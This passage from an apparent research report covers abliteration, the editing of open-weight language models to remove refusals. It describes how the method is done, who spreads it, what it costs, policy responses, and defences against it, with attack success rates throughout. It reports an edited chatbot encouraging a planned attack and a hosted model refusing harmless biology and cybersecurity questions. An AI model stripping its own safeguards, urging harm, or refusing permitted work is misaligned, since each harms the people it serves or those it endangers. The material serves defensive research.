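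Removing refusal therefore gives an attacker roughly the model's existing abilities, which have grown quickly. On MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning, the edited versions of Gemma 2 27B scored 42 to 45%, and those of Gemma 4 31B scored 85 to 86%. MMLU-Pro does not measure skill at harmful tasks, but a newer model that refuses a few more requests after editing could be much more useful to an attacker than an older one that refuses almost none.

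## Who uses models with refusals removed, and how have hosts and governments responded?

People who want a model that doesn't refuse seldom need to edit one themselves, because others have already published thousands of edited copies. Most are on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 NPR story on WXXI News, reports over 6,000 abliterated models there, up from about 600 in 2024.

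### Why the counts differ

NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, put the number at "more than 5,000" in September, below NPR's figure from May. Neither explains how it counted. Three studies do explain their methods: Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), *Consiglieres in the Shadow*; Sokhansanj (2025), *Uncensored AI in the Wild*; and Garcia, May and colleagues (2026), *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, from the security company 10a Labs. But they count all "uncensored" models, including those whose makers removed refusals by fine-tuning or by merging models.

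| Study | Data up to | How it found the models | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | March 2025 | Classifier trained on known examples | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Keywords in names, tags and descriptions | 8,608 |
| Garcia and colleagues | March 2026 | Keywords and known accounts, then sorting by a language model | 12,360 |

Only 3,471 of the 12,360 entries that Garcia and colleagues counted are original uncensored models. Another 8,164 are compressed copies, which store each weight less precisely so the model fits on an ordinary computer, and the remaining 725 are merged models and datasets.

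The counts also depend on the search method. Sokhansanj's keywords included "roleplay", so his count may include models whose makers never altered the refusals. Garcia and colleagues used a language model to sort their 17,727 search results. It rejected 30% as irrelevant, but no human checked its labels.

Sokhansanj also recorded 43.1 million downloads, compared with 38.4 million at the time for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Download counts don't measure the number of users, because someone who runs a model on a fresh cloud machine each day downloads it each day. The total also leaves out about a tenth of the models, for which Hugging Face gave no figure. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which would come to about 179 million, or four times Sokhansanj's total, although their data end about six months before his. The totals evidently depend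 a great deal on which popular models a study counts as uncensored.

### From specialist skill to a paid service

Removing refusals from a model took some knowledge of how transformers work until a free tool automated the job in late 2025. According to Garcia and colleagues, people published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the tool's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of accounts producing them grew from roughly 640 to 1,055.

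The tool probably doesn't account for the whole increase. It was used for 54% of new originals in early 2026. The other 155 or so a month came from other or unidentified methods, and that is still well above the earlier 89 a month, though some of the unidentified ones may also have been made with the tool.

Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times that users had made more than 3,500 models with the tool, and that he had removed refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Both claims are his own and appear in The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

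Applications built on uncensored models began to multiply before the tool existed. Garcia and colleagues found about 30 new ones a month on GitHub in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, as software that installs and runs a model with one command matured. Easy installation seems to have mattered more to developers than a large choice of models.

Running a large model still takes expensive hardware, but users don't need their own if someone else hosts the model. Hosted uncensored models were rare in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found one among the 529 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. Venice.ai sells access to both mainstream and uncensored models, and an independent developer made one of the uncensored models specifically for the company.

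Around the start of September 2026, a Palo Alto start-up called Abliteration began selling access to a modified version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that the company used orthogonalization, the kind of weight edit that Arditi and colleagues introduced. The company says the model's reasoning and coding skills "carry over unchanged", a stronger claim than Young's measurements on other edited models would support.

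*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the model's weights because of cybersecurity risk and planned to release them about two weeks after launch. Abliteration now advertises its version of the model for offensive cyber work that other models refuse. A short delay gives defenders some time to prepare but doesn't affect what people do with the weights after release.

A company that hosts a model can block requests and close accounts, which restores some of the control lost when the weights were published. Abliteration told Gizmodo that its models won't write descriptions of child sexual abuse or self-harm. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that customers can switch on their own moderation layer and that the company was working on preventing violence. But the company had no robust identity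 checks, so a customer whose account was closed might open another.

### What people say they use them for

Sellers mention security testing more than any other use. Abliteration's co-founder told TechCrunch that defenders need to model bad actors in order to "move as fast as possible". Some security firms agree, according to SC Media, while others would rather fine-tune a model for the purpose. Sam Hunter of NCITE told WXXI News that police could use a modified model to simulate terrorist attacks.

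Over-refusal is another reason people use these models. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it declined harmless questions about biology and cybersecurity, and Gizmodo thinks Abliteration is targeting developers with this complaint. Others object to the rules themselves. Weidmann complains that a "very small set of entities" decides what a model may discuss. What counts as unsafe varies by country. Sokhansanj based some of his test prompts on Chinese regulations on generative AI, so a model can fail his test by answering a question that is lawful where the user lives.

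The applications on GitHub give some idea of demand. Of the 1,643 that Garcia and colleagues found, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% processed documents. The researchers classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing safeguards, and the rest as ambiguous. A language model made these judgements too, and a program's stated purpose doesn't show that anyone used it to do harm. Together, the applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a "like"), an average of seven each.

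### Demonstrations and actual misuse

Much of the public alarm comes from demonstrations. On 22 April 2026, NCITE let members of the US House of Representatives try modified models behind closed doors. *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), a Politico report reprinted by the House Homeland Security Committee, describes how the committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked one model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. At a second demonstration on 1 September, a chatbot answered "Yes, you should" when a staff member asked whether to go ahead with the attack it had just planned.

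These sessions showed that the models will answer, but neither NCITE nor the committee reports checking whether the plans would have worked or went beyond what a web search turns up. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) reports that six models edited by Orr's company, Alice, which sells AI security services, answered 96 to 100% of 110 harmful prompts. The same limit applies to this result.

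NCITE goes too far when it describes abliterated models as having no guardrails. Sokhansanj tested 20 published uncensored models, and they complied with 80.0% of unsafe prompts on average, against 19.2% for unmodified ones. (He counted nonsense and errors as non-compliance, so not all of the remaining 20% were refusals.)

Evidence of real misuse is thin. WXXI News has three reports, all anecdotal:

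- Several accounts on X said that they had made pornography with abliterated models.
- Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building, according to the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit.
- On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted help with scam calls received a recommendation for Weidmann's tool.

Each case relies on a person's own account of what they did or would like to do, and nobody has confirmed a victim or an attack. The better-known cases involve ordinary hosted models. The Politico report mentions the suspect in a deadly shooting at Florida State University, who allegedly discussed his plans with ChatGPT, and a hacking campaign that used Claude.

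The lack of known cases of misuse is weak evidence either way about whether the modified models are safer, because misuse could easily go unnoticed. A company can search its own records after a crime, but a model run on a private computer leaves no record with any company.

Hunter worries more about the encouragement these models give than about their instructions. Some abliterated models respond to a plan for a bomb with cheerful enthusiasm, and he fears how this could affect someone with no other social contact. The concern seems reasonable, but so far it is based on observing the models in tests.

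### What hosts and licences can do

Hugging Face has responded to such models mostly by labeling them. Lin and colleagues found that, under its content policy, it had put a "Not-For-All-Audience" label on the pages of 16.52% of the uncensored models in their collection.

Deleting a model has limited effect because other accounts repackage it. One major redistributor's account, with 936 compressed copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after Garcia and colleagues had collected their data, but they report that downstream copies persist. A host that wanted to reduce the supply would do better to start with redistributors than with the people who edit models, since three accounts made 52% of all the compressed copies. However, some redistributors mainly convert ordinary models, and those would disappear too. Weidmann is preparing ways to keep his tool available if hosts remove abliterated models.

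Developers can also forbid harmful uses in the licence. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that licences with acceptable-use policies account for a growing share of downloads on Hugging Face, mainly replacing licences that allow any use. Such a policy gives the developer grounds to act against a company that sells a modified model under its own name, but it is much less useful against an anonymous account or a person working at home. A developer that chooses the MIT licence, as Z.ai did for GLM-5.3's predecessor, has no such grounds, because that licence lets anyone modify and sell the model.

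### Who is responsible after a modification?

Congress has paid attention to modified models but has done little about them. In the same month as the first demonstration, Garbarino and the chairman of the House China committee opened an investigation into the risks of adopting Chinese AI models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The investigation concerns the models' country of origin, but refusals can be removed just as easily from American open-weight models.

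In July 2026, two House members proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act". According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order top AI firms to slow down or shut down dangerous models. Such an order could work for a model on a company's own servers, but not for copies that people have already downloaded.

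The federal government's pre-release checks on new models are voluntary and, Gizmodo reports, exempt open-source models. No federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards, so a company like Abliteration breaks no federal AI safety rule by removing them.

In the European Union, the AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies such a model generally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. That threshold suits companies that retrain models on a large scale, but computing is a poor measure of how much an edit changes a model's safety. Abliteration can take minutes, so a person could remove every refusal from a model and stay far below the threshold.

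### Restriction or open access

People who want restrictions mostly object to the sale of models with refusals removed. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "alarming" that US companies sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. This argument gets stronger as the models improve. NPR, citing the International AI Safety Report, reported that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones.

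Weidmann replies that AI models are tools, and that criminals will use them as they use other tools. He also argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. This second argument is stronger, because AI companies can run their own models without safeguards even if the public isn't allowed to. But it doesn't address the worry about a lone attacker, who needs only one capable model.

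Researchers at the University of Waterloo built a tool for simulating attacks on open-weight models and concluded that current defences don't appear strong enough to guarantee a model's safety after release. One of them, Rambhatla, still calls such models "essential to AI research and accountability" in the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. Someone can accept this argument for publishing weights and still oppose hosting or selling versions with refusals removed.

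A government could accept Rambhatla's argument and still regulate paid services, where it can hold a company responsible. This would mainly stop customers who lack the hardware or patience to run a model themselves. Anyone with a suitable computer could still download the original weights and remove the refusals, unless developers find a way to make refusals harder to remove.

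## Can a model be trained to refuse even after the direction is removed?

Once a model has learned one way of refusing, ordinary safety training does little to make it learn a second. A developer can change this by removing the direction during training while still training the model to refuse. The model can then lower its loss only by computing the refusal some other way.

Researchers hope that such training makes refusal less localised, which can mean several things. Safety training could affect more tokens of the answer, so that forcing the first few no longer determines the rest. More layers could contribute to refusal, or more directions could represent it. The model could also have several mechanisms that can each produce a refusal when the others fail. A model can have some of these properties without the others, and a high refusal rate after an attack doesn't show which ones it has.

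### Training with the direction removed

In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) began by comparing ablation with other attacks. They collected prompts that four kinds of jailbreak had successfully disguised, and measured how the disguises shifted the activations of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. All four jailbreaks shifted the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they restored the activations' usual position along that direction, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. Arditi's group had seen a similar effect with one suffix on one small model. Yu and colleagues concluded that ablation could stand in for many attacks during training, using a fraction of the computation.

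Their method, ReFAT, fine-tunes a model on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless ones paired with helpful answers. For each harmful request $x$, it removes the refusal direction at every layer with probability $p$. If $H$ stands for the normal activations, $\tilde{H}$ for the activations without the direction, and $y$ for the desired answer, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -p\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x, \tilde{H})\big] - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x, H)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x, H)\big].$$

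Suppose the model gives a refusal a probability of 0.9 with the direction intact and 0.1 with it ablated. The two losses are −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 and −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30. With $p = 0.5$, the ablated case contributes about 95% of the loss on harmful requests, and so most of the pressure on the model to change.

Fine-tuning also changes the activations, so ReFAT recalculates the direction every four steps from small samples of harmful and harmless requests. This takes about 50% more forward passes than ordinary fine-tuning but no extra backward passes. R2D2, an older method that searches for adversarial suffixes during training, needs 2,566 forward passes for every one that ordinary fine-tuning needs.

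Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, took a different approach. Their method, DeepRefusal, calculates a single direction before training and keeps it fixed, but removes it at random places. The activation at layer $l$ and token $t$ becomes

$$h_t^{(l)\prime} = h_t^{(l)} - Q_l M_{l,t}\,\hat{r}\hat{r}^\top h_t^{(l)},$$

where $Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. With $p = 0.5$, a given activation loses the direction a quarter of the time. The model has to produce a refusal whichever layers and tokens the ablation hits, which Xie and colleagues describe as rebuilding refusal from a jailbroken state.

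DeepRefusal also starts some training answers with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text and trains the model to refuse from that point. The loss is the usual negative log-probability of the desired answer, with a weight of 0.2 on these examples and 0.8 on the others. Training took about 45 minutes on one data-centre GPU.

The table gives the success rate of directional ablation on each model, as measured by each method's own developers. The middle column shows a control that used the same training data without ablation.

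| Method and model | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | Training with ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFAT, Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| ReFAT, Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| ReFAT, Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |
| DeepRefusal, Llama 3 8B | 92.5% | 83.5% | 0.2% |
| DeepRefusal, Llama 2 7B | 90.4% | 73.3% | 36.9% |
| DeepRefusal, Gemma 7B | 78.9% | 77.5% | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the ablation rather than the additional refusal examples in every row except ReFAT on Gemma 7B, where the examples alone accounted for about two thirds of it. But the two methods can't be ranked from this table, because the two groups used different prompts, classifiers and versions of the attack. Even for the original Llama 3 8B, the attack success rates they measured differ by 39 points.

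Neither method lowered scores on tests of knowledge by much. With DeepRefusal, Llama 3 8B's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 63.6% and its GSM8K score from 75.4% to 72.4%. Its score on MT-Bench, which rates the quality of conversation out of 10, fell further, from 6.89 to 5.94. Ordinary refusal training lowered it to 6.27, so ablation accounts for only part of the loss. In Yu and colleagues' own test, ReFAT lowered the same model's MT-Bench score from 7.24 to 6.98.

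### Which direction, and how often

Brugere and colleagues object that training a model to refuse with one direction removed leaves harmful and harmless prompts separable, so an attacker can estimate a new direction from other prompts, another layer or another token. In DeepRefusal's tests on Llama 2 7B, ablating the original model's refusal direction in the defended model never succeeded, but ablating a direction estimated from the defended model itself succeeded on 36.9% of prompts. On Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, estimating a new direction did not help the attacker.

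Xie and colleagues' defense became much weaker when they recalculated the refusal direction during training. Ablation succeeded on 75.8% of prompts in Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.2% when they trained with a fixed direction. Using a separate direction for each layer gave 77.4%. They found the recalculated directions unstable and often unable to control refusal, so removing them during training may not have simulated a real attack. These results are hard to reconcile with ReFAT's, since ReFAT also recalculates a direction for every layer. However, their variant kept the rest of DeepRefusal's procedure, so it did not replicate ReFAT.

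Xie and colleagues also varied the ablation probability $p$ in Llama 3 8B:

| Ablation probability $p$ | Success of ablation attack | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

(The paper's main results give 0.2% for $p = 0.5$, not 3.3%.) Mild ablation barely helped, perhaps because the direction survived in enough places for the model to keep relying on it. Protection appeared at some $p$ between 0.3 and 0.5, and over-refusal rose steeply beyond that. Complete protection from this attack would have required accepting a model that refused about two fifths of harmless requests that sound alarming.

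Another possible weakness of ReFAT is that it removes the direction only on harmful requests, so a model could learn to refuse whenever the direction is missing, without getting any better at recognising harm. Yu and colleagues' over-refusal tests wouldn't detect this, because they ran them on models with the direction intact. DeepRefusal removes the direction on harmless examples too, which makes this shortcut much less useful.

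### Protection over tokens and over directions

Making refusal persist further into an answer and making it withstand ablation are different tasks. Xie and colleagues tested the two parts of their method separately on Llama 3 8B.

| Training | Success of ablation | Success of prefilling |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful openings only | 77.7% | 3.0% |
| Ablation only | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| Both | 0.2% | 0.4% |

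Each kind of training protected the model against the attack it simulated but did little against the other. So shallow safety training and reliance on one direction are partly separate weaknesses, even if repetitive refusals contribute to both.

The same experiment is good evidence that DeepRefusal creates another route to refusal, since the model kept refusing after the researchers removed the direction. But it doesn't show what the new route looks like. The model may use several directions at once, or one new direction that the attack missed. Xie and colleagues infer the rebuilt mechanism from the model's behaviour, and Yu and colleagues also rely on behaviour to argue for ReFAT.

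Yu and colleagues' example answers suggest that the protection can take effect after an answer has begun. Under ablation, the ReFAT version of Llama 3 8B often began in a chatty tone like the original model's, but then refused. Some adversarial suffixes still worked, often by getting the model to respond in Italian or informal English. The harmless prompts used to estimate the direction contained little of either, and Yu and colleagues recommend more varied prompts.

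### Longer refusals

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, changed the refusals in the training data without simulating any attack. They suspected that short, uniform refusals concentrate the refusal signal in one direction. Their Extended-Refusal data therefore pairs each harmful request with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason for it. For example, the response to a request about faking email addresses for phishing explains email spoofing in general terms before the refusal.

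The researchers used GPT-4o to write such answers for 4,289 harmful requests, added 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers, and fine-tuned three models on the mixture. The method needs no special loss function. To attack each model, they tried every candidate direction and kept the one that removed the most refusals while leaving at least 70% of answers coherent.

| Model | Usual refusals, after ablation | Extended refusals, after ablation |
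|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% |

The extended-refusal models refused every test request before the attack, and their refusal rates fell by at most 9.1 percentage points after it, compared with about 80 for the original models. A judge model produced these figures by classifying answers as safe or unsafe, so they may count some incoherent answers as refusals, and 10.9% of the edited Llama's answers were incoherent. A second classifier gave similar refusal rates after the attack, from 89.3% to 94.6%, but it also judged safety, so it may have made the same error.

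Ablation damaged the extended-refusal models more than the originals. MMLU scores fell by 4.6 points in the extended-refusal version of Llama 2 7B and 5.2 in that of Qwen2.5 1.5B, compared with 0.7 and 1.3 points in the original models. Abu Shairah and colleagues think refusal had become entangled with the models' other abilities. If so, the damage would deter an attacker. But the extended-refusal version of Qwen2.5 3B kept most of its refusals after ablation and lost only half a point on MMLU, so the protection does not always depend on damaging the model's other abilities.

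The researchers also measured the distance between the average final-layer activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Ablation reduced this distance by 38% in the original Qwen2.5 1.5B and by 13% in the extended-refusal version. They attribute the defended models' continued refusals to this smaller reduction. The Llama figures don't fit that explanation well, because after ablation the distance was 83.3 in the original model, which rarely refused, and only 61.0 in the extended-refusal version, which usually refused.

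The distance between two averages doesn't show how many directions separate the groups, so the claim that longer refusals disperse the signal over many dimensions is an inference. Extended refusals are designed to span more tokens, and their openings vary with the topic. In Labunets's experiment with OLMo 2 1B, more varied openings also made ablating one direction less effective, which supports the general idea. The variety might matter more than the reasons given for refusing.

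### Training against the most vulnerable layer

ReFAT and DeepRefusal make refusals more likely under ablation. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, instead make harmful answers less likely. Their method, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), simulates an edit to each layer in turn and selects the one that most raises the probability of a known harmful answer $y^-$. It then trains the model against that edit with the loss

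$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ar}} = -\log\big(\mathrm{CE}(\tilde{f}(y^-), y^-) + \varepsilon\big).$$

Here $\tilde{f}$ is the edited model, $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, and CE is the cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the harmful answer's tokens. A larger cross-entropy means the answer is less likely. Raising it from 1 to 2 lowers the loss by about 0.69, and so does raising it from 2 to 4, so the loss falls more slowly as the answer becomes less likely. A second term trains the unedited model to keep refusing. ART calculates the gradient of the first term at the edited weights but applies it to the original weights, which avoids differentiating through the edit.

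In Gemma 3 1B, ART reduced the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%. Kuo and colleagues also added ART to two defences against harmful fine-tuning: TAR, which simulates such fine-tuning during training, and SEAM, which is designed so that harmful fine-tuning ruins the model's general abilities. Adding ART reduced abliteration's success rate from 76% to 55% with TAR and from 80% to 64% with SEAM. ART alone raised Gemma's refusal rate on harmless instructions from 0% to 11%.

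These rates look worse than ReFAT's partly because Kuo and colleagues used a stricter test. They tried many edits on each prompt and counted it as broken if any edit produced a harmful answer. Still, attacks on the Gemma versions with ART succeeded 49 to 68% of the time, depending on the other defence and on whether the attacker also prefilled an opening. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes this as an important limit of the method.

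Results on Llama 3.1 8B show why a developer might combine defences. ART alone reduced the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65%, but left that of harmful fine-tuning unchanged at about 77%. With both ART and TAR, abliteration succeeded on 67% of prompts and fine-tuning on 43%.

ART should make a model less dependent on any one layer, because each update targets the most vulnerable one. However, Kuo and colleagues did not measure whether refusal had spread across layers. Their simulated edits and test attacks changed only one layer at a time, so the results provide little evidence about the broader edit by Arditi's group, which removed the direction from every layer.

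### Redirecting harmful answers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, aimed at the activations that produce a harmful answer instead of those that produce a refusal. Their method, representation rerouting, runs harmful text through the original model and a copy in training. It pushes the copy's activations to be perpendicular to the original's, while keeping activations on ordinary text close to what they were:

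$$\mathcal{L} = c_s \max\big(0, \cos(h_{\text{orig}}, h_{\text{new}})\big) + c_r \big\|h'_{\text{orig}} - h'_{\text{new}}\big\|_2.$$

The activations $h$ come from harmful text and $h'$ from ordinary text. If the original activation is (3, 4) and the copy's is (4, 3), their cosine similarity is 0.96 and the first term is large. Moving the copy's activation to (4, −3) brings the similarity to zero. Because of the maximum in the formula, a negative similarity doesn't reduce the term any further. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and gradually shifts to an equal balance.

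The harmful training text often consists of answers without the requests that led to them. A model such as Llama 3 would refuse many of those requests, so if they were included, its activations would represent a refusal. Training on the answer alone targets the activations that occur when the model writes a harmful answer after an attacker has bypassed refusal. The redirection can interrupt that answer at any token, so the protection extends throughout it.

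In Llama 3 8B, an attack on the model's internal representations succeeded on 91.2% of prompts before circuit-breaker training and 8.7% after it. The success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 84.9% to 3.3%, and the MT-Bench score barely changed. Zou and colleagues measured the redirection directly by comparing the directions and lengths of activations before and after training. Their results don't show that the model has redundant routes to refusal, and when the training interrupts an answer, the output may be gibberish rather than a refusal. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) later reported a 100% success rate with a modified attack on the input vectors, which requires access to the weights.

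### Disturbing activations in any direction

Latent adversarial training doesn't assume that the attacker will use the refusal direction. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, let an optimiser search for the most damaging disturbance. For a harmful request $x$ with a harmful answer $\tilde{y}$ and a refusal $y$, training alternates between two steps:

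$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta), \tilde{y}\big), \qquad \min_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta^*), y\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the part of the model before the disturbance and $g_\theta$ the part after it. The first step finds a disturbance $\delta$, of length at most $\epsilon$, that makes the harmful answer as likely as possible. The second step adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model refuses anyway. Sheshadri and colleagues disturbed four evenly spaced layers, only at the prompt tokens.

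On Llama 3 8B, they combined this with ordinary refusal training and disturbances to the initial token vectors. The success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 48.8% to 6.8%, compared with 13.5% for refusal training alone. For adversarial suffixes, it fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, compared with 3.9% for refusal training alone. They did not test the model with the token-vector disturbances alone, so we can't tell from these figures how much the deeper disturbances added.

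None of their jailbreak tests removed the refusal direction. When Yu and colleagues applied that attack to the published Llama 3 8B version, it succeeded on 45.0% of prompts, compared with 53.3% for the original model. One reason for the small difference may be that the disturbances used in training were limited in size and applied only to the prompt, at four layers, while ablation acts at every layer and continues as the model writes its answer.

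Sheshadri and colleagues expected training against attacks on a model's activations to remove the internal mechanisms behind harmful behaviour more thoroughly, and they judged its success by jailbreak resistance. But Abbas's group found that refusal was more concentrated in a Llama 2 7B model trained this way. Such training can therefore make a model harder to jailbreak without spreading its refusals over more directions.

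## Can the refusal direction be hidden from the attacker?

Abliteration depends on an accurate estimate of the refusal direction. ReFAT and DeepRefusal train the model to refuse even if the attacker finds the direction and removes it. Several defences from 2026 instead try to make the attacker's estimate inaccurate, so that the attacker removes something the model doesn't need for refusing.

If a developer has only hidden the refusal direction, an attacker who found it could remove it and stop the refusals. A model whose refusal mechanism had been strengthened would keep refusing even then. One failed attack is not enough to establish whether the mechanism is hidden or stronger, because the attacker may have targeted the wrong direction.

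### Refusal aliases

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, moves the refusal signal to an arbitrary direction. The method, AMRA, first edits matrices that write to the residual stream. If $y$ is the output of such a matrix and $a$ is a random vector, the alias, the simplest version changes the output to

$$y' = y + (a - \hat{r})\,\hat{r}^\top y.$$

This replaces the part of $y$ along the refusal direction with the same amount of $a$. With $\hat{r}$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $a$ = (0.8, −0.6), the output (3, 4) has a component of 5 along the refusal direction and becomes 5 × (0.8, −0.6) = (4, −3).

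Later layers respond to (3, 4) as a refusal signal, but not to (4, −3). Truong therefore also corrects the matrices that read from the residual stream, so that each produces nearly the same output as before. Truong derives the correction by comparing activations with and without the aliases. The method requires no further training.

The alias stays fixed once the developer saves the weights. Harmful prompts still differ systematically from harmless ones, but in a different direction, so an attacker can recover some of the signal by computing the difference in means again. Truong tested this by re-estimating the direction on the defended models. In Gemma 2 9B, ablation lowered a refusal score from 7.1 to −16.0 without the defence, and to −1.3 with it. The score was still negative with the defence, which means the attack partly worked. The defence also cut the model's accuracy on GSM8K from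 56.2% to 33.6%.

In Llama 3 8B the side effects were small, but so was the benefit. The score after ablation was 5.7 without the defence and 7.8 with it, compared with 10.0 before any attack. Other researchers have removed most of this model's refusals by ablation, but here even the undefended model kept a clearly positive score, so the attack was probably too weak to test the defence. Truong tried no other attack, and acknowledges that AMRA makes the refusal direction harder to locate but does not strengthen it.

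### Decoy directions

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, leave the refusal direction where it is and add a larger difference between harmful and harmless prompts. They edit a few MLP neurons that contribute little to the model's output. Each edited neuron measures the activation's position $a$ along the refusal direction, and writes to the residual stream along a decoy direction $u$ perpendicular to it:

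$$\delta = s\,\beta a^2\,\sigma(\beta a)\,u, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The constants $s$ and $\beta$ control the size of the decoy. If both are 1, a position of −1 produces a decoy of length 0.27 and a position of 4 produces one of length 15.7. Harmful prompts lie further along the refusal direction, so they get a much larger decoy than harmless ones.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can protect refusal. Let the refusal direction be (1, 0) and the decoy direction be (0, 1). At an early layer, harmful and harmless prompts differ only along the decoy direction, by (0, 24). By a later layer, the model has added its refusal signal, and the difference is (7, 24). Dividing this by its length, 25, gives the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction, (0.28, 0.96), which is mostly decoy.

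Suppose the attacker ablates each layer's own estimate. The edit at the early layer removes the decoy, so only the refusal signal, (7, 0), reaches the later layer. Its position along the attacker's estimate is 0.28 × 7 = 1.96, and ablation leaves

$$(7, 0) - 1.96\,(0.28, 0.96) \approx (6.45, -1.88).$$

About 92% of the refusal signal survives. But if the decoy were still there, ablation would remove the refusal signal too, turning (7, 24) into (0, 0), because ablating a difference in means always makes the two means coincide at that layer. This may be partly why the position of the decoys matters. Muhamed and colleagues put them at or before the layers that refusal depends on.

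They also prove a limit on how far the attacker's estimate $d$ can overlap with the directions that cause refusal. With one refusal direction and one estimate, the overlap is

$$\frac{|\hat{r}^\top d|}{\|d\|},$$

or 7/25 = 0.28 in the example. A stronger decoy makes it smaller. An attacker who removes $k$ directions at once forces the defender to plant $k$ strong decoys, and if their total strength is limited to $B$, each can have a strength of at most $B/\sqrt{k}$. A budget of 24 buys one decoy of strength 24 or four of strength 12.

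The experiments show this trade-off. Dividing the edited neurons into four groups with different decoy responses raised the success rate of single-direction ablation from 10% to 27%, but cut that of an attack on 16 directions from 5% to 2%. (Another experiment in the paper gives 39% for the 16-direction attack on an undivided decoy, so the size of the benefit is unclear.)

Random decoys lowered the success rate of ablation on Llama 3 8B only from 85.1% to 72.3%. Muhamed and colleagues therefore adjusted the decoys by gradient descent, simulating the attack at each step and penalising changes to refusals and to answers on safe prompts. The optimised decoys lowered the rate to 1.8%. They also reduced the success of an automated search for weight edits from 88.7% to 18%. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 1.3 points, and the model answered 91.6% of harmless requests that sound alarming, down from 94.8%.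 One optimisation run takes about two minutes on a data-centre GPU.

The attack worked much better when the researchers estimated a new direction after each ablation, for up to eight rounds. It then succeeded on as many as 65% of prompts, even against a version with eight groups of decoys. The repeated edits damaged the model, whose MT-Bench score fell to 5.82, compared with 7.89 for the original. Still, the result suggests that an attacker can remove much of the refusal mechanism despite the decoys.

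### Corrupting one layer and repairing the next

The decoy stays in the residual stream unless something removes it. *Bait-and-Recover* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a temporary false signal instead. It adds a small trained component, the bait, to one layer and another, the recovery, to the next. The bait writes against the refusal direction, which makes the activations leaving its layer more alike for harmful and harmless prompts. It also writes a marker in a perpendicular direction, which the recovery can use to restore the refusal signal. Anyone who measures the activations between the two components gets a corrupted estimate of the refusal direction, while later layers work with activations close to the originals.

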